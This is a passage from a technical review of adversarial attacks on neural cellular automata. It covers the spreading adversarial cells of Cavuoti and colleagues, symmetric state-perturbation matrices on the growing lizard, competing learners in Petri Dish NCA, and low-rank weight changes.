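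Results from other models suggest that an NCA can grow many patterns without being fragile. In *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025), one NCA grows all ten digits, and a condition vector selects which. After half the active pixels were deleted at random, the digits recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps. But random damage is a much weaker test than optimised signals, and if the vector remains available during repair, the cells don't have to store which digit they belong to. *EngramNCA* (2025) ties each pattern to a seed cell that never changes, and grows lizard parts or polygons from one set of weights. If the conjecture is right, it should apply most to models like the 16 geckos, where the altered pattern itself determines what grows next. With an unchanging seed, an attacker might have to control the seed cell or keep overriding its signals.

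## Adversarial cells that spread and replace the original cells

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, the lizard turned red only when 60 per cent of its cells were adversarial, and those cells stayed where they were placed. Cavuoti and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to using the method in biology, since replacing so many cells in a living organism would be difficult. They wanted to start with a few cells in one place, so they let the adversarial cells multiply and replace the original ones.

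A standard NCA cannot represent adversarial cells replacing the original ones. It tracks whether a cell is alive, but it has no record of which of two rules the cell follows and no way to switch a position from one rule to the other. Cavuoti and colleagues' model adds both.

### The two-type model

The cell state grows from 16 numbers to 17. It still has three colours and twelve hidden channels, but it now ends with two alpha values, α₁ for the original type and α₂ for the adversarial type. A cell is mature in a type if that type's alpha exceeds 0.1, and it can be mature in only one type at a time. Cavuoti and colleagues justify this restriction by treating the types as having different DNA, with no intermediate type.

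New cells can grow only beside mature cells of their own type. With f₁ for the original rule and f₂ for the adversarial one, this determines which network updates each cell:

| State of the cell | Mature neighbours | Rule that updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mature, original | Any | f₁ |
| Mature, adversarial | Any | f₂ |
| Not mature | Original only | f₁ |
| Not mature | Adversarial only | f₂ |
| Not mature | Both types | The average of f₁ and f₂ |
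| Not mature | None | None; the program sets the state to zero |

The fifth row describes a contested spot. Leaving out the random switch, its update is:

sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + ½ · [f₁(Nᵢ(t)) + f₂(Nᵢ(t))]

Before perception, the program adds α₁ and α₂ and puts the sum where the single alpha used to be, so neither network reads the two values separately. The frozen original network therefore receives the same kind of input as in its training. Cavuoti and colleagues considered a weighted sum, which would have favoured one type, and a random choice between the two alphas, for which they saw no good biological interpretation. With the plain sum, a cell can detect a living neighbour but not its type. The two types can still leave different values in the hidden channels, and the adversarial rule can learn to respond to these differences, while the original rule can't because its weights no longer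 change.

Each network can write only to its own alpha. If f₁ would raise alpha by 0.04 at a contested cell and f₂ would raise it by 0.06, averaging the two updates raises α₁ by 0.02 and α₂ by 0.03. Cavuoti and colleagues chose the average so that neither rule would be privileged. With averaging, if the two rules were identical, each alpha would rise by half the usual amount and their sum by the full amount, so the grid should behave like an ordinary NCA. The match isn't quite exact under the published rules, because a contested cell with α₁ = α₂ = 0.06 is mature in neither type, whereas in an ordinary NCA it would have an alpha of 0.12 and count as mature.

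### How one cell changes hands

Only f₁ updates a mature original cell, so an adversarial neighbour can't lower the cell's α₁ directly. But the neighbour can change its own colours, hidden channels and α₂, which the original cell perceives through its filters. If these values make f₁ compute a negative alpha increment several times in a row, α₁ eventually falls below 0.1. Cavuoti and colleagues call this apoptosis, the biological term for programmed cell death.

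If the position also has a mature original neighbour, it is now contested, and the adversarial rule influences it more directly. Half of every increment to the colours and hidden channels comes from f₂, and f₁ reads these channels when it computes the next step. If α₂ then rises above 0.1 while α₁ stays below it, the cell becomes adversarial, and the original cells behind it have a new adversarial neighbour.

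A rule trained to maintain a lizard must contain some conditions under which alpha falls or stays low, because it has to stop growth at the lizard's outline. Cells just outside the outline have mature neighbours and could grow, but the rule keeps them below the threshold. Adversarial cells might kill healthy ones by reproducing the signals that normally mark the outside of the body, or by using values that never occur in an undisturbed lizard. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

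### What the loss had to include

When Cavuoti and colleagues trained the adversarial cells on image error alone, the cells never took over, probably because the first step of a takeover makes the image worse. When an original cell dies, it leaves a hole, which increases the error until an adversarial cell fills the hole with the right colour. Gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss, so it is unlikely to train the adversarial cells to create these holes before they can fill them.

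They therefore added a penalty for surviving original cells:

L = L_target + λ · N_old

L_target is the distance from the target image, N_old is the number of original cells left, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The count N_old can't guide training because it changes only when a cell crosses the threshold. Cavuoti and colleagues instead penalised the sum of α₁ over the whole grid. Lowering one cell's α₁ from 1.0 to 0.9 reduces this sum even though the cell is still alive, so training receives a signal before any cell dies.

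The penalty caused a new problem. Just after the injection almost every cell is original, and the penalty is close to its maximum. The cheapest way to reduce the loss was to replace cells fast, at the expense of the picture. Measuring the loss only much later would give the adversarial cells time to work carefully, but it would also allow them to destroy the picture and rebuild it before the measurement. Cavuoti and colleagues instead added up the loss over many steps, with weights that depend on the step n:

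L = Σ [λ₁(n) · L_target(n) + λ₂(n) · N_old(n)], summed from n_start to n_end

With a constant λ₂, an original cell would add the same penalty at every step it survives, so replacing cells faster would still reduce the total penalty. If λ₂ instead starts near zero and rises later, original cells add little penalty early on and much more if they survive to later steps. The image term is measured at many steps, so it penalizes a period of destruction even if the final picture is perfect.

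The researchers thus made takeover an explicit goal in these experiments. A rule that had only learned to show a different picture did not spread by itself, even though spreading was possible on the grid.

### Changing colour and shape

In their first three tests, Cavuoti and colleagues changed what they call static properties, which can be seen by comparing photographs taken before and after. They turned a green lizard red, removed a lizard's tail and turned a bug into a butterfly. Each original pattern was a persistent NCA. After it had grown for 60 steps, they replaced a 2×2 square at a random place inside the body with adversarial cells. These four cells are less than 1 per cent of a lizard with 500 cells. By step 500, the adversarial cells had taken over the whole pattern in all three tests and showed the new picture.

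The random position of the square makes the task harder. The loss compares the result with the target pixel by pixel, so the new lizard has to appear exactly where the old one was. Adversarial cells start with no information about whether they are in the head or a leg. They can get it only from the states of the original cells around them, which differ from one part of the body to another, and they must do so before replacing those cells.

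Cavuoti and colleagues ranked the tests by difficulty, with the red lizard easiest and the butterfly hardest. They explain that removing the tail is harder than turning the lizard red because the adversarial cells have to occupy the whole body before they remove the tail. The butterfly needs a new shape and a new colour pattern at once.

They also compared the square with a "spray pattern", in which adversarial cells start at random positions scattered over the body. Training from a small square was much harder, but rules trained that way usually also worked when the cells were scattered, while rules trained on scattered cells did not work from a square. This may be because adversarial cells that start in a single square must advance through a long series of original cells, while scattered cells only have to close the short gaps between them. A rule that can cover the long distance can also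 close the short gaps.

In the supplement *Changing static properties*, adversarial cells trained from the 2×2 square also removed the tail when they started as a scattered 1 per cent of the body or as a single cell. The rule for turning the bug into a butterfly worked with 1 per cent and 10 per cent scattered cells. The single cell is the most informative case because it has no adversarial neighbour at first and must take over its first new position alone. Like most results in this line of work, these are individual videos without success rates, so they show that a takeover from one cell is possible but not how often it succeeds.

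### Stopping decay

In a second group of tests, Cavuoti and colleagues tried to make patterns persistent without changing their appearance. They used three patterns trained with the simplest "growing" method, which reach their target and then fall apart. They again introduced the adversarial cells at step 60, when each pattern had just reached its target. This was much harder than the static tests because the adversarial cells had to replace the original ones before the pattern was lost.

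| Pattern | Decay without adversarial cells | Steps left after injection | Adversarial cells at the start of training runs | Other start that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | At about step 200 | 140 | A 3×3 square | 1 per cent, scattered |
| Butterfly | Vanishes at about step 120 | 60 | 3 per cent, scattered | 1 per cent, scattered |
| Firework | Explodes at about step 140 | 80 | About 50 per cent, scattered | None reported |

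From these results, Cavuoti and colleagues hypothesise that the longer a pattern takes to decay, the fewer adversarial cells it needs. The lizard fits, since it took the longest to decay and was the only pattern that a square could save. Attempts to train the butterfly from a square failed, which a rough calculation makes unsurprising. A round pattern of 500 cells is about 25 cells across. The adversarial cells can advance at most one cell per step, about half the updates are skipped, and each original cell has to die before an adversarial one can replace it. Sixty steps is little time for them to spread through the pattern from a square. If 3 per cent of the same 500 cells are adversarial and scattered, each of the 15 only has to fill a patch about six cells across.

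But the firework contradicts the hypothesis, because it allowed 20 more steps than the butterfly yet needed about 17 times the share of adversarial cells. The results in the supplement weaken the hypothesis further, since the lizard and the butterfly both survived with 1 per cent scattered cells, although one allowed 140 steps and the other only 60. Among the three scattered starts, the share doesn't fall steadily as the time increases.

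How a pattern decays explains the order better. In the butterfly, the adversarial cells took over exactly when the original cells vanished. They had to kill very few cells, because the original rule was already emptying the grid. In the firework, the original cells multiply as the pattern explodes, so the adversarial cells have to replace a growing population, and any original cell they miss can start the explosion again. Cavuoti and colleagues give two reasons for the 50 per cent, the explosion and the shortage of time. Their general hypothesis includes only the shortage of time, which the comparison with the butterfly supports less well.

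These percentages are also only the shares with which training succeeded, not measured minimums. The butterfly's rule, trained at 3 per cent, worked at 1 per cent, and the firework's rule might work with fewer than half the cells. To test the effect of time alone, one could inject adversarial cells into the same growing lizard at steps 60, 90, 120 and 150 and find the smallest share that works at each. To test the effect of decay, one could train many growing rules for one picture from different random weights, pick some that shrink and some that explode at about the same step, and repeat the search for the smallest share.

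Cavuoti and colleagues describe the result as stopping ageing in an existing NCA. This is true of the picture, since the lizard remains visible past the point where it used to decay. But the adversarial cells have replaced the cells that would have decayed, and the original rule is no more durable than before. Unlike the cells of an ordinary persistent NCA, the new cells have to take over a body that is already grown and keep its picture intact in the same place.

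### How different the adversarial rule has to be

An adversarial rule trained from random weights often ended up far from the original rule. For a biologist this would be a problem, since it would mean rewriting a cell almost completely. Cavuoti and colleagues therefore looked for an adversarial rule close to the original one. They wrote the new weights as the old ones plus a change,

w_new = w_old + Δw

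and added the size of the change to the loss:

L = L_target + λ₁ · N_old + λ₂ · |Δw|²

They tried this on the change from a green to a red lizard, in four combinations. The weights started either at random values or as a copy of the original rule's weights, and the penalty λ₂ was either 0.01 or zero. Training continued until the loss fell below 0.01, at which point they could no longer tell the images from the target by eye. They then measured the size of Δw and the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights:

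cos(w_old, w_new) = ⟨w_old, w_new⟩ / (|w_old| · |w_new|)

A value of 1 means the two sets point in the same direction. For two unrelated random sets of about 8,000 weights, the value would be within a few hundredths of zero.

Training with the penalty produced a rule close to the original, even from random weights. A red lizard can therefore take over a green one without a fundamentally different network. This is a favourable case, however, because the adversarial rule has to grow the same shape, so much of what the original rule does remains useful. Turning a bug into a butterfly might require a much larger change.

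The other finding is that starting with fewer adversarial cells led to a larger Δw and a lower cosine similarity. A rule that has to spread from a few cells needs more extensive changes than one that begins in many places, so someone hoping to minimise an intervention would have to trade off the number of cells altered against how much each is altered.

Two networks can have very different weights and still behave identically. The standard rule has 128 hidden units, and reordering them together with their connections leaves every output exactly the same. The large weight distances of rules trained from random weights without a penalty may partly reflect such reordering, so they don't prove that those cells behave very differently. The penalised runs are more informative because they provide an example of a nearby rule that works, though an even closer one may exist.

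Many weights may have changed even when |Δw| is small, because the squared penalty favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. Changing all 8,000 weights by 0.01 gives a |Δw|² of 0.8, about the same as changing a single weight by 0.9. Mutations and gene editing are more often like the single-weight change, since they alter a few places and leave most of the genome as it was. A penalty on the number of altered weights would fit that comparison better, but these experiments don't show how many would have to change.

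### What the hand-set rules assume

Training produced the adversarial rule, but the researchers designed the conditions under which the two cell types compete. Sinapayen, in *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), describes the model as having two sets of rules encoded explicitly through "hand-designed constraints". The constraints treat both types alike. Neither can write to the other's alpha, and each has an equal share in a contested spot.

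The same conditions apply to both rules, but the adversarial rule has an advantage. It trains against the original rule on grids where the two types meet, while the original rule has never encountered another type and can't adapt. The types are hidden from both rules, but only the adversarial rule can learn to work around this. The ban on writing to the other type's alpha, however, protects the original cells. Without it, an adversarial rule could have cleared contested spots by setting α₁ to zero, and the takeover would not have shown what the original rule responds to.

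Another assumption is that no living cell switches to the other rule, although an original cell can die and an adversarial cell can grow in its place. This affects which biological comparisons fit the experiment. *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, 2025) compares the takeover to introducing viruses into a host. But a virus enters a cell and uses its machinery, whereas the adversarial cells here displace their neighbours. An invasive plant would be a closer parallel, as would a tumour in some respects.

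Sinapayen instead treats an NCA as a world whose single rule works like its laws of physics, so that several organisms can live under the same rule. In most NCA studies, including those in which one organism parasitises another, each organism has its own rule. When all organisms share one rule, the experimenter doesn't have to decide how two rules share a position, because the organisms differ only in their cell states.

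Stovold tested what happens when two organisms meet on such a grid. Two geckos grown close together from an ordinary NCA tend to lose their outlines and sprout new growths. Stovold added a 17th channel for identity, which cells can read and write, and trained three models that otherwise followed the original method. The control had no target for the extra channel. The second model was trained to show the value 1.0 in every living cell, and the third to copy whatever value the seed contained. For each model, he grew 560 pairs of geckos for 1,000 steps, varying their distance, their vertical offset and the time between the two seeds.

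The two models with an identity value behaved much more consistently than the control, whose errors varied more widely at every distance except the largest, where the geckos barely interacted. Sometimes one gecko moved away from the other, although training had involved neither movement nor a second gecko. Most of the improvement came with a single shared value. When both geckos carry 1.0, the identity channel doesn't distinguish them, so the cells can't have relied on recognising a foreign identity. Having to maintain a fixed value throughout the body seems to have stabilised the pattern in some other way.

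In Stovold's model, identity is part of the state and cells can overwrite it, whereas in the two-type model of Cavuoti and colleagues, the program enforces each cell's type and neither rule can read it. Stovold's geckos also never had to resist a rule trained to replace them, so their stability is weak evidence of how they would fare in a takeover.

### When every rule keeps learning

The frozen original rule is perhaps the most consequential of these assumptions, and a later line of work drops it. Zhang, Risi and Darlow, in *Petri Dish NCA* (2025), put up to 15 NCAs on one grid of 256×256 cells and trained all of them while the simulation ran. The networks had up to about 500,000 parameters each. None of them had a picture to grow. Each had to cover as much of the grid as possible, with the loss

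Lᵢ = −log Σ Aᵢ(x, y)

where Aᵢ(x, y) is the aliveness of NCA i at one position, a number that plays the part of the alpha values and that the networks cannot read.

NCAs also compete for a position more directly than in the two-type model. The cell state contains attack channels and defence channels. Every NCA that is alive at a position or next to it proposes an update, and the program compares the attack values in each proposal with the defence values in its rivals' proposals. The better an NCA's attack matches a rival's defence, the higher its strength. The softmax function converts these strengths into weights that add up to 1, and the new cell state is the weighted sum of the proposals. A fixed background takes part in every contest, which keeps pressure on the NCAs even where they have no rival.

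*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) gives the survival threshold as 0.4. An NCA whose share of a position falls below this dies there, and its remaining share goes to the others. At most two NCAs can therefore occupy the same position. With two NCAs and no background, a lead of d in strength gives the stronger one a share of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of 0.3 gives shares of 0.57 and 0.43, so both survive. A lead of 0.5 gives 0.62 and 0.38, so the weaker one loses the position. An NCA can lose a position simply because its rival's proposal is stronger, whereas in the model of Cavuoti and colleagues an original cell dies only if its own rule lowers its alpha.

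The results of Zhang and colleagues are preliminary and mostly visual. Some NCAs formed pairs whose territories grew and shrank together, some kept competing in a stable way, and groups of three produced spiral waves. Although each NCA was trained to cover as much of the grid as it could, not every simulation ended with one NCA covering all of it. This could mean that takeover depends on a victim that can't learn, but the results don't establish that.

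Later experience with the same system suggests, however, that continued learning doesn't guarantee that a threatened rule survives. Berdica and colleagues found that the system depends heavily on its training settings and often ends in a frozen state, in noise or in a monoculture, where a single NCA dominates the whole grid. They suggest that once one pattern of interaction dominates, gradient descent tends to reinforce it. The project page, Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA*, also mentions early extinctions and proposes a short pretraining phase to make sure every NCA is alive at the start. A rule that is losing territory also has less and less of the grid on which to apply what it learns.

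To avoid these outcomes, Berdica and colleagues ran 30 such grids in parallel and scored each on how much its behaviour differed from earlier behaviour and from that of the other grids. Every five rounds, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring grids. With seven NCAs per grid, several coexisted in almost every frame, and species diversity reached about 82 per cent of its maximum. Because this procedure discards monocultures, which score badly, the result shows that lasting coexistence is possible but not how often learning alone would produce it.

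A second successor, Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* (2026), protects weak species during training. It replaces the separate growth losses with a shared loss that gives most weight to the species with the least territory. Small species also receive a bonus in each contest, and a species that has almost died out returns as five new seed cells in random places. In one run with five species, Darlow erased part of a wall at about step 550. The nearest species quickly spread through the gap and dominated the area beyond it. The displaced species pushed back over roughly the next 400 steps, until the borders settled again.

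Sakana AI's *Digital Ecosystems*, which announced this work, attributes such recoveries to learning, which it says stabilises the system by pushing back species that overextend. This is true of the system as built, but the loss was designed to favour whichever species is losing. Darlow credits this balancing loss with slowing the invaders, and points out that because dying species return automatically, it is impossible to tell whether any balance would last without help. In a separate comparison of runs from the same saved state, which did not test recovery from an invasion, he found that the balance between species depended on how the networks learned. With plain gradient descent, the five species reached a stable balance. With the Adam optimiser at a high learning rate, one species briefly captured about 75 per cent of the grid, and with momentum at a high rate, one species was permanently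 shut out.

None of these systems isolates the effect of freezing the victim, because they also differ from the two-type model in the goal, the contest and the size of the networks. An experiment could isolate it by keeping the lizard as the target and injecting the same 2×2 square of adversarial cells into three grids. The original rule would be frozen in the first grid, still training to keep the lizard green in the second, and trained against earlier takeovers but then frozen in the third. If the original cells resisted equally well in the second and third grids, preparation would matter more than learning during the attack. That would be useful to know, because learning during the attack gives the original cells an advantage that no cell has by itself. The gradient descent that updates their weights uses a loss computed over the whole grid, while each cell sees only its neighbours.

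## Perturbing the states of all cells at once

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* perturbs the states of all the lizard's cells while leaving each cell's original rule unchanged. This global perturbation produced stable tailless and red lizards, which adversarial cells in fixed positions did not reliably produce.

### One matrix for every cell

The perturbation is a 16×16 matrix A. At each step, the program multiplies the state of every living cell by A and cuts off any value outside the range from −3 to 3. With the matrix placed after the cell's own update, one step is:

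sᵢ(t + 1) = clip(A · [sᵢ(t) + mᵢ(t) · f(Nᵢ(t); θ)], −3, 3)

Randazzo and colleagues describe the clipping as a minor detail that helps to stabilise the model. They also required A to be symmetric, so that any two channels affect each other equally. This leaves 136 free parameters, less than 2 per cent of the number in the lizard's rule. Training starts from the identity matrix I, which leaves the states unchanged, and adjusts A by gradient descent much as in the lizard's original training, while the weights θ stay frozen.

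Multiplying out the brackets, and leaving out the clipping, gives:

sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + (A − I) · sᵢ(t) + mᵢ(t) · A · f(Nᵢ(t); θ)

The grid therefore develops exactly as if every cell ran a different rule, with the increment (A − I)·s + m·A·f instead of m·f, even though the attacker has changed no weights. This probably explains much of the attack's success, because a global perturbation leaves no unaffected cells to pull the pattern back towards the green lizard.

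### Why multiply instead of add

A simpler perturbation would add the same 16 numbers to every state. Randazzo and colleagues rejected this because they often wanted to suppress something, which means bringing a value to zero and keeping it there. Suppose a hidden channel has the value 2 and the perturbation adds −0.04 at every step. If the cell's rule doesn't react, the value reaches zero at step 50, but by step 100 it is −2, and without clipping it would keep falling. It stays at zero only if the cell's own increment there is exactly +0.04. Multiplying by 0.9 avoids this because the change shrinks along with the value. The 2 becomes 1.8, then 1.62, and after 50 steps about 0.01.

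A matrix can do the same to a combination of channels. Take two hidden channels, x and y, and the symmetric perturbation

x′ = 0.95x − 0.05y
y′ = −0.05x + 0.95y

Adding the two lines gives x′ + y′ = 0.9 · (x + y), and subtracting them gives x′ − y′ = x − y. The sum shrinks by a tenth at each step, while the difference stays the same. These two combinations correspond to eigenvectors of the matrix, which are directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning. The factors, 0.9 and 1, are the eigenvalues.

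| Step | x | y | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

After 50 steps, the sum has fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of its starting value. The cells have lost any information they encoded in the sum but kept what they encoded in the difference, and both channels are still nonzero.

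This calculation leaves out the cell's rule, which keeps adding to the state. If the rule adds 0.05 to the sum v at every step, then

v(t + 1) = 0.9 · [v(t) + 0.05]

and v settles at 0.45, where the tenth that the matrix removes equals the amount the rule adds. With the random switch blocking half the cell's updates, the average is about half that, because the matrix acts at every step and the rule only at every other one. Pushing v down to 0.05 without the switch would take an eigenvalue of 0.5. How strong the perturbation must be therefore depends on how persistently the frozen rule restores the signal.

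### Six altered lizards

Randazzo and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each of six target lizards: one tailless, one headless, one red, one blue and two with severed limbs. In their video, they apply each matrix from the seed until step 500, switch it off until step 1,000 and then apply it again. The matrices worked on both growing and complete lizards. As with the adversarial cells, the evidence is visual, and the researchers judged success by how closely the lizards resembled the targets.

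The two recoloured lizards are weaker evidence of hijacked communication than they may seem, because the matrix covers all 16 channels, including the four visible ones, and so can lower green or raise red directly in each cell. Adversarial cells could not directly change the original cells' channels. A fairer comparison would be to restrict the perturbation to the 12 hidden channels, which leaves 78 free numbers, and check whether the lizard still turned red.

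Removing a tail is harder to explain, because the same matrix acts on every cell and doesn't receive its position. Its effect can differ between cells only because their states differ. For eigenvectors qⱼ of length 1 with eigenvalues λⱼ, the change to a state s is:

(A − I) · s = Σⱼ (λⱼ − 1) · (qⱼ · s) · qⱼ

The product qⱼ · s measures how much of the combination qⱼ the cell's state contains. If the state contains none of it, the cell is not directly affected, however small λⱼ is. To remove the tail and spare the body, training has to find combinations that are strong in the cells that grow the tail and weak elsewhere.

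Such combinations are plausible. In *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation*, Sato, Masumori and Ikegami grouped the cells of growing NCAs by the similarity of their states. In a lizard, separate groups matched the body, limbs, head and tail by around step 32, and later split into finer groups. They also estimated that the states in mature patterns vary in three to six independent directions, compared with about 12 for random states of the same size. These results suggest that body parts have distinctive states, but that there is limited room to change one feature independently of the others.

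The headless lizard was the least successful of the six. The perturbation also removed details elsewhere, such as the white markings on the back. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the best matrix training could find suppressed a "structure" that contained both the head and the white colouring. In terms of the formula, qⱼ · s would be large in both places, so no choice of λⱼ could affect one without the other. A perturbation that responded nonlinearly to each cell's state might separate them.

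A trained matrix probably works only on the NCA it was trained for. Sato and colleagues found that the hidden channels form different groups in different training runs, even for the same picture. Renumbering the 12 hidden channels, along with the weights connected to them, would give an NCA that grows an identical lizard, but the old matrix would suppress the wrong channels.

### Weakening and reversing a perturbation

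Symmetry makes it easy to describe what happens when the perturbation becomes stronger or weaker. A real symmetric matrix factors as A = QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are 16 perpendicular eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue is 1, the perturbation does nothing, so D = Λ − I measures how far A departs from having no effect. Randazzo and colleagues multiply this departure by a number k:

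Aₖ = Q(kD + I)Qᵀ = kQ(Λ − I)Qᵀ + QQᵀ

Because QΛQᵀ = A and QQᵀ = I, this simplifies to:

Aₖ = k(A − I) + I = kA + (1 − k)I

Calculating Aₖ therefore doesn't require finding any eigenvectors. The final formula would also work for a matrix that isn't symmetric. Symmetry guarantees that every Aₖ acts along the same perpendicular directions and that only the factors change, from λⱼ to 1 + k(λⱼ − 1).

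As Randazzo and colleagues lowered k from 1 to 0 in the tailless perturbation, the tail became more complete. When they made k negative, the lizard grew a longer tail than normal, although neither the original rule nor the matrix had been trained on a long-tailed lizard. As k moved further from zero, the pattern became unstable and eventually grew without limit, which they compare to cancer. They attribute this growth to the perturbation disrupting the balance between cell growth and death.

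The two-channel example shows how one perturbation can have all these effects. Suppose the cell's rule no longer adds a fixed amount but corrects the sum v towards a normal value of 1, closing a tenth of the gap at each step:

v(t + 1) = (1 − 0.1k) · [v(t) + 0.1 · (1 − v(t))]

| k | Factor applied by the perturbation | Value at which v settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
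| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| −1 | 1.10 | 11 |
| −1.2 | 1.12 | None; v grows without limit |

With positive k, the perturbation damps v and the rule pushes it part of the way back. With slightly negative k, the perturbation amplifies v and the rule corrects it downwards, so v settles above normal. Once the perturbation amplifies v faster than the rule can correct it, v has no resting value. Clipping would cap the numbers in a real cell, but it would not keep the pattern from spreading across the grid. The table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the values of k at which a real lizard pattern becomes unstable, because a lizard's tail isn't a single number.

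### Combining two perturbations

The same algebra gives a rule for applying two separately trained perturbations, A and B, with strengths k_A and k_B. It adds their departures from the identity:

comb(k_A, k_B) = I + k_A(A − I) + k_B(B − I) = k_A·A + k_B·B + (1 − k_A − k_B)·I

If A and B have the same eigenvectors, their effects along each one add up. If A multiplies a direction by 0.9 and B multiplies it by 0.8, the combination multiplies it by 1 − 0.1k_A − 0.2k_B. In practice, two trained matrices won't have the same eigenvectors, and Randazzo and colleagues expected the combination to get worse the more the eigenvectors differed.

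They hypothesised that a combination could remain stable as long as k_A + k_B is at most 1, since every perturbation they had tried was stable for k between 0 and 1. There is some mathematical support for this. If both strengths are also non-negative, the combined matrix is a weighted average of A, B and I. Because these matrices are symmetric, the eigenvalues of their average stay within the range of their own eigenvalues, so the combination never amplifies or damps any direction beyond the extremes that already occur in A, B and I. This doesn't guarantee a stable lizard, because stability also depends on how the frozen rule responds.

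Combining the tailless perturbation with one that removes the legs, while keeping k_A + k_B at 1, mostly gave the expected mixture, but the pattern also began to move vertically across the grid. Other pairs had similar side effects. With both perturbations at full strength, the matrix is A + B − I, which can lie outside the range covered by the separate matrices. Randazzo and colleagues expected this to cause more disruption, but the lizard came out almost as intended, though it still drifted. They built an online playground for trying other mixtures and were surprised by how many worked. Patterns were generally more stable when each k was at most 1, and usually less stable with negative values.

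The lizard can drift because the rule cannot detect or reverse a change in its position. Cells have no access to their coordinates, and when the lizard has moved three pixels up, each of its cells has the same neighbourhood as the corresponding cell had before. A small imbalance, with cells growing slightly faster at the upper edge and dying slightly faster at the lower one, is enough to move the picture. The original training penalised any such imbalance because it compared the lizard with a target in a fixed place. The training of A and B did the same for each perturbation separately, but no training had covered their combination.

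### Why the lizard recovers

When Randazzo and colleagues stopped the perturbation at step 500, the original lizard returned. Stopping it replaces A with I in the equation for one step, so every cell runs the original rule again. That rule had learned to regrow missing parts, so it can repair a tailless lizard like any other damaged lizard, without any memory of the attack. In the two-channel example with k = 1, the sum is 0.47 when the perturbation ends. The rule then closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, and after 50 steps the sum is within 0.003 of normal.

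The altered lizard could persist only if it were a resting state of the frozen rule. The perturbation can move the grid into such a state if one exists, but it can't create one. The rule for the digits may have had such a state in the cases where hijacked digits never recovered. The lizard rule was trained to maintain and repair one green lizard, which also trained it to have no other resting states nearby.

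Randazzo and colleagues found no altered pattern that outlasted its perturbation, and attribute this partly to the lizard's ability to regenerate. They suspect that other models would recover less well. Their result is only weak evidence that a lasting change is impossible, because training never rewarded one. They describe the phase without perturbation as outside the training conditions. To train for a lasting change directly, one could apply A for 100 steps, run the grid without it for several hundred more, and compute the loss only at the end. If this failed for a regenerating lizard but succeeded for one that had never trained on damage, the difference would support their explanation.

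"Recovery" here also refers only to the picture. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a case study of the long-term behaviour of trained NCAs, found that their states keep oscillating rather than reaching a fixed point. After a disturbance, the states did not properly return to their earlier oscillation. They may have settled into a different one, which the training allows because its target specifies only the visible colours. A lizard could therefore regrow its tail while its hidden channels still differed from those of an undisturbed lizard. In the video, the perturbation worked again after 500 steps without it, so any remaining difference did not make the lizard immune.

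An attacker of a self-repairing pattern therefore has to keep up the perturbation, alter the rule or find another resting state that the rule will maintain. Keeping up the perturbation is demanding because the attacker must reach every cell at every step. While it lasts, though, self-repair may help the attacker. Under a constant A, the grid behaves as if it had a modified rule, and the tailless lizard is a stable pattern of that rule. If someone cut off a leg during the perturbation, the cells might regrow the leg but not the tail. They might also fail to rebuild anything, because the matrix could suppress signals that repair depends on. Masumori and colleagues hypothesise that fluctuations in the cells' states help self-repair and are not just noise, and a matrix that damps some directions would damp those fluctuations.

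An attack can also exert a sustained influence through the input. In *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata*, the researchers cut the real pet out of a photograph, leaving a grey area, and filled that area with optimised pixels. The cells read the photograph at every step, so the altered pixels keep acting on them, just as the matrix does. This attack needs no access to the cells' states, but it only works on an NCA that continues to read an input.

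### Perturbations that the NCA learns to use

In Goal-Guided NCA, Sudhakaran and colleagues used state perturbation to control cells. They cite the symmetric matrix as a particularly effective way to change cells' behaviour, but they add a vector to the hidden channels instead of multiplying the whole state by a matrix. Randazzo and colleagues had ruled out this kind of perturbation, but it works here because the NCA trains together with the small network that produces the vector. The rule can therefore learn increments that balance the vector once the right picture has formed, which a frozen rule would do only by luck. The program also clips all states to between −10 and 10.

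The moving salamander responds to five commands: up, down, left, right and stay. Each command, including stay, is a trained, fixed list of 32 numbers, one for every hidden channel, for a total of 160 parameters. During training, the target moved one pixel in the chosen direction every eight steps. After training, the salamander followed paths it had not been trained on, with abrupt changes of direction, for thousands of steps and on a grid three times as wide as the training grid. A perturbation had also made the lizard drift, but that movement was accidental.

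Sudhakaran and colleagues warn that naively nudging the cells of an ordinary NCA can set off a chain reaction in which the whole pattern collapses. Their own model withstands large, repeated changes of state because its training included them. Whether a pattern can be steered through its states therefore depends heavily on what changes the rule was trained on, which makes the frozen lizard's resistance easier to interpret. A model like theirs may also be easier to hijack, since anyone who can write to its hidden channels needs only the right vector, and the designers have already trained a set of them.

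### Changing the weights of all cells

The global perturbation acts like a modified rule, so one could also modify the rule's weights directly. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Levin and colleagues did this to study how evolution might change the proportions of an animal. They used low-rank adaptation, a method common in the fine-tuning of language models, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

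W = W₀ + β · U · V

With rank one, U is a single column and V is a single row. Every weight in the layer can change, but the changes follow one pattern, and β sets their strength. In an NCA with 32 channels and 12,416 parameters, changing both layers this way requires 320 trainable numbers, equal to 2.6 per cent of the parameter count.

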